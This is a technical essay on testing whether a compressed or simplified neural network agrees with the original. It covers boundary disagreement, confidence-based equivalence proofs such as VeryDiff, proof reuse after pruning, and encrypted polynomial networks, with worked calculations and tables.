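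Calibration alone doesn't make this calculation accurate, because it describes all inputs with the same *p* together, and *g* may flip only some of them. Among 1,000 loan applications at 0.52, *f* might be right on 70% of the 500 from new customers and 34% of the 500 from existing ones, which averages to 52%. If *g* flips only new customers, each flip adds 0.40 errors on average, ten times the predicted increase. If it flips only existing customers, each flip removes 0.32 errors on average. If *f* is badly calibrated overall, the prediction is wrong even when *g* flips inputs at random.

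The objection can still largely hold when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed illness is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Expected harm is lowest if we flag every patient whose probability of illness is at least 0.1, since at that probability the two labels have the same expected harm (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If *f* uses this threshold, flipping a label close to it still adds little expected harm.

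Disagreements near the boundary can matter a lot if the classifier *f* keeps a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed illness does nine. If the simplified model changes "ill" to "healthy" for a patient with a 0.52 probability of illness, expected harm rises by 0.52 × 9 − 0.48, or 4.2 units. The same change at 0.95 adds 8.5 units, only about twice as much. Changing "healthy" to "ill" at 0.48 reduces expected harm by 3.8 units. Boundary disagreement counts harmful and helpful changes equally, so a tester should report the two directions separately when the errors are not equally harmful.

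### Uses that depend on where labels change

Expected error is the right concern when *g* will replace *f* and the goal is to get as many cases right as possible, but it is irrelevant when *g* only describes *f*'s decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment under European data protection law, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and that handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result.

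A misplaced boundary makes that information wrong. If *f* approves incomes of at least 40,000 and *g* approves incomes of at least 39,000, an applicant with 37,000 who relies on *g* will aim for 39,000, apply again and be refused a second time. The two models disagree only between 39,000 and 40,000, where *f* may be close to undecided, but applicants who follow *g* will aim for that range. A lender that can run *f* could avoid the problem by searching for the label change in *f* directly. It needs *g* only if it wants to give out a short general rule.

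Tredowicz and colleagues found the same weakness in their image surrogates. Across twenty classes, the surrogates tended to reject fewer similar images when the classifier placed more of those images within 5 logits of the class (rank correlation −0.78). When a surrogate accepts an image that the classifier rejects, its explanation accounts for the surrogate's error, not the classifier's decision. A surrogate that matched the classifier on every input would avoid this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that enforce this match, but how hard that is depends strongly on the type of surrogate.

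In a regression test, by contrast, engineers rerun stored inputs after changing a program and look for any output that differs, because other software or people may rely on the old one. A flip at 0.52 fails this test just as a flip at 0.95 does. Singh argues that phrases such as "negligible degradation", often used to describe compressed language models, are claims of equivalence, although the usual evidence is a small difference in accuracy. That evidence may be weakest when comparing two compressed versions of one model. They resemble each other more than either resembles the original, and if cancellation grows with similarity, it hides the most disagreement in that comparison.

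Engineers can sometimes prove that two models give identical outputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents Emerge, a method for checking whether two implementations compute the same function. Emerge joins their computation graphs and uses rewrite rules to group equivalent steps. This suits a reimplemented model, but pruning and quantisation change the function itself, so pruned or quantised copies nearly always fail a strict test. Li and colleagues, who developed SimCert, object that it is wasteful to reject an efficient copy over a negligible chance of failure.

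### Carrying a proof from *f* to *g*

Engineers may have proved a property of *f*, such as that a collision-avoidance network gives the same advice for every input in a certain region. A single flip in that region makes the property false for *g*, so a low flip rate is not enough to show that the property holds for *g*.

Li and Li (2025) reuse as much of the old proof as they can in *MUC-G4*. Their solver tries combinations of active and inactive neurons to find an input that violates the property, and the proof shows that every combination leads to a contradiction. For each combination, they extract a minimal contradictory set of constraints. After compressing the network, they check which of these sets are still contradictory, rule out the matching combinations, and search only the rest. On collision-avoidance and handwritten-digit networks, much of the proof still held, and verification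 was faster than starting again. The recheck is necessary because the proof about *f* alone does not settle whether *g* satisfies the property.

The margin lemma offers a shortcut, since the property carries over if *f*'s margin everywhere in the region is more than twice the largest score error. Whether this condition holds depends on the smallest margin in the region, even if inputs with such small margins are rare.

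Some services run neural networks on encrypted data, using an encryption scheme that supports little beyond addition and multiplication. Engineers therefore make a copy of the network in which a polynomial replaces each neuron's activation function. The polynomial is accurate only within a fixed range. Outside that range it diverges, and the output becomes useless. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) slightly altered ordinary images and corrupted a CIFAR-10 network's output for about 47% of them. They then designed copies with ranges wide enough for every permitted input and a proven limit on the output error.

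If that limit were 0.1 per score, the label could not change where *f*'s margin exceeds 0.2, so only inputs with margins of 0.2 or less would need checking. In the unprotected version, an overflow can change the output by any amount, so the label can change at any margin, and a test near *f*'s boundary could miss the change.

### Requiring agreement only where *f* is confident

Teuber and colleagues exclude inputs near the decision boundary. Proving that two networks give the same label throughout a large region requires showing that *f*'s boundary inside it has not moved at all. They argue that this is typically impossible after pruning, because pruning always changes a network's behaviour. Earlier methods avoided the difficulty by proving equality only in small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs.

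Their alternative, confidence-based equivalence, covers a large region but requires equal labels only where *f*'s top probability is at least *c*, with *c* between 0.5 and 1. This implies a minimum gap between the scores. If class *i* has a probability of at least *c*, any other class *j* has at most 1 − *c*. Since the softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the difference in their logits,

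$$e^{z_i - z_j} = \frac{p_i}{p_j} \ge \frac{c}{1-c} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The gap is at least 2.2 logits at *c* = 0.9 and 4.6 at *c* = 0.99.

With two classes, $p_j$ is exactly 1 − $p_i$, so the converse also holds, and a gap of at least ln(*c*/(1−*c*)) implies a confidence of at least *c*. The requirement then covers every input outside the margin band with κ = ln(*c*/(1−*c*)), plus the inputs whose margin is exactly κ.

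With more classes, a wide gap doesn't guarantee high confidence. If the top class leads nine tied competitors by 2.2 logits, its probability is only 0.5. VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, checks every input with the required gap, including ones like this. A successful proof therefore rules out flips everywhere outside the logit-margin band, whatever the number of classes. If the proof fails, the cause may be an input on which *f* was not confident.

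The gap also makes the proof practical. VeryDiff sends a whole region of inputs through both networks together and computes a bound on how far their values can differ at each layer. If *f*'s winning class leads by at least 2.2 logits and the lead can change by less than that between the networks, the label can't flip. When the labels must match everywhere, *f*'s lead may be arbitrarily small, so a bound on the difference can't rule out a flip. Consistent with this, tracking the difference slowed proofs of plain label equality but sped up confidence-based proofs, by a factor of up to 677 at *c* = 0.99.

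Teuber and colleagues show that the confidence-based version is still coNP-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as proving plain label equality. They don't show that it is coNP-complete, because their argument for plain equality doesn't cover the softmax.

The main experiment used networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 confidence-based queries about pruned and retrained copies, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was about 325 times.

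Some of the guarantees were very narrow. For three networks, neither tool could prove equivalence below *c* = 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 logits. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest confidence at which networks built from logic gates provably keep their label under small input changes. On census data, when larger changes were permitted, no valid input could reach the confidence the search returned, so the guarantee covered no inputs. A report of confidence-based equivalence should therefore state what share of real inputs reaches *c*.

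That share also depends on how *f* assigns confidence. An underconfident *f* puts few inputs above *c*, so the guarantee covers little. If *f* is poorly calibrated, a proof of equal labels still holds, but the excluded inputs may not be the doubtful ones. Teuber and colleagues accept this dependence because they treat *f* as trustworthy.

### When a person handles the uncertain cases

The clearest case in which boundary flips don't matter seems to be a classifier that acts only on confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered version "cat" with 60%. If the system rejects every prediction below 80% confidence, it doesn't act on the wrong label.

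One paper adapts VeryDiff's method to compare a single network's predictions on two similar inputs. Its condition is two-sided, meaning that it forbids different labels only when both predictions are confident. The adapted method verified networks with up to 500 ReLU units in a layer, whereas earlier work on this kind of robustness had reached 15 units.

The same two-sided condition could apply to *f* and *g* on a single input. In the table, a person reviews every case where the model's confidence is below 0.8.

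| *f* | *g* | Effect of replacing *f* with *g* | Forbidden if *f* is confident | Forbidden if both are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, 0.55 | Cat, 0.60 | None, a person decides either way | No | No |
| Dog, 0.95 | Cat, 0.60 | A person now decides | Yes | No |
| Dog, 0.95 | Cat, 0.95 | The automatic decision changes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog, 0.55 | Cat, 0.95 | *g* decides a case that *f* would have referred | No | No |

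The last row is a problem for both conditions because once *g* replaces *f*, the system uses *g*'s confidence, and *g* can make confident automatic decisions on inputs that *f* was unsure about. Boundary flips are harmless here only if *g* is also unsure about those inputs. A tester can check this by counting the inputs in the band that *g* labels differently from *f* with a confidence of at least 0.8.

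### What each measure permits

Like Teuber and colleagues, Lee and colleagues say it is typically infeasible to establish equality over all inputs. Lee and colleagues test inputs near the boundary, which Teuber and colleagues' confidence-based equivalence leaves out, but they don't test the inputs that confidence-based equivalence covers.

Suppose *f* has two classes, *c* is 0.9, and 10% of inputs lie in the matching margin band, where κ = 2.2. Boundary disagreement is 15%.

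| What the tester knows | What *g* may still do | Highest possible global disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary disagreement only | Flip every input outside the band | 91.5% |
| Confidence-based equivalence only | Flip every input in the band | 10% |
| Both | Flip 15% of the inputs in the band | 1.5% |

If the tester has both results, *r* is zero and global disagreement equals the band's share times its flip rate. If *f*'s probabilities are also accurate for the inputs that *g* flips, each flip in the band adds at most 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 expected errors. The copy can then lose at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 8 points if the tester has only the proof.

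The two results can be combined only if they use the same cutoff. If the proof holds from *c* = 0.99 but the band stops at 2.2 logits, neither result covers inputs with margins between 2.2 and 4.6. The proof also applies only to a stated region of the input space, whereas the flip rate comes from a sample of real inputs. If 3% of real inputs fall outside that region, *g* could flip all of them, and the limit on global disagreement rises from 1.5% to as much as 4.5%. The 15% is an estimate, so a careful calculation would use the upper end of its interval.
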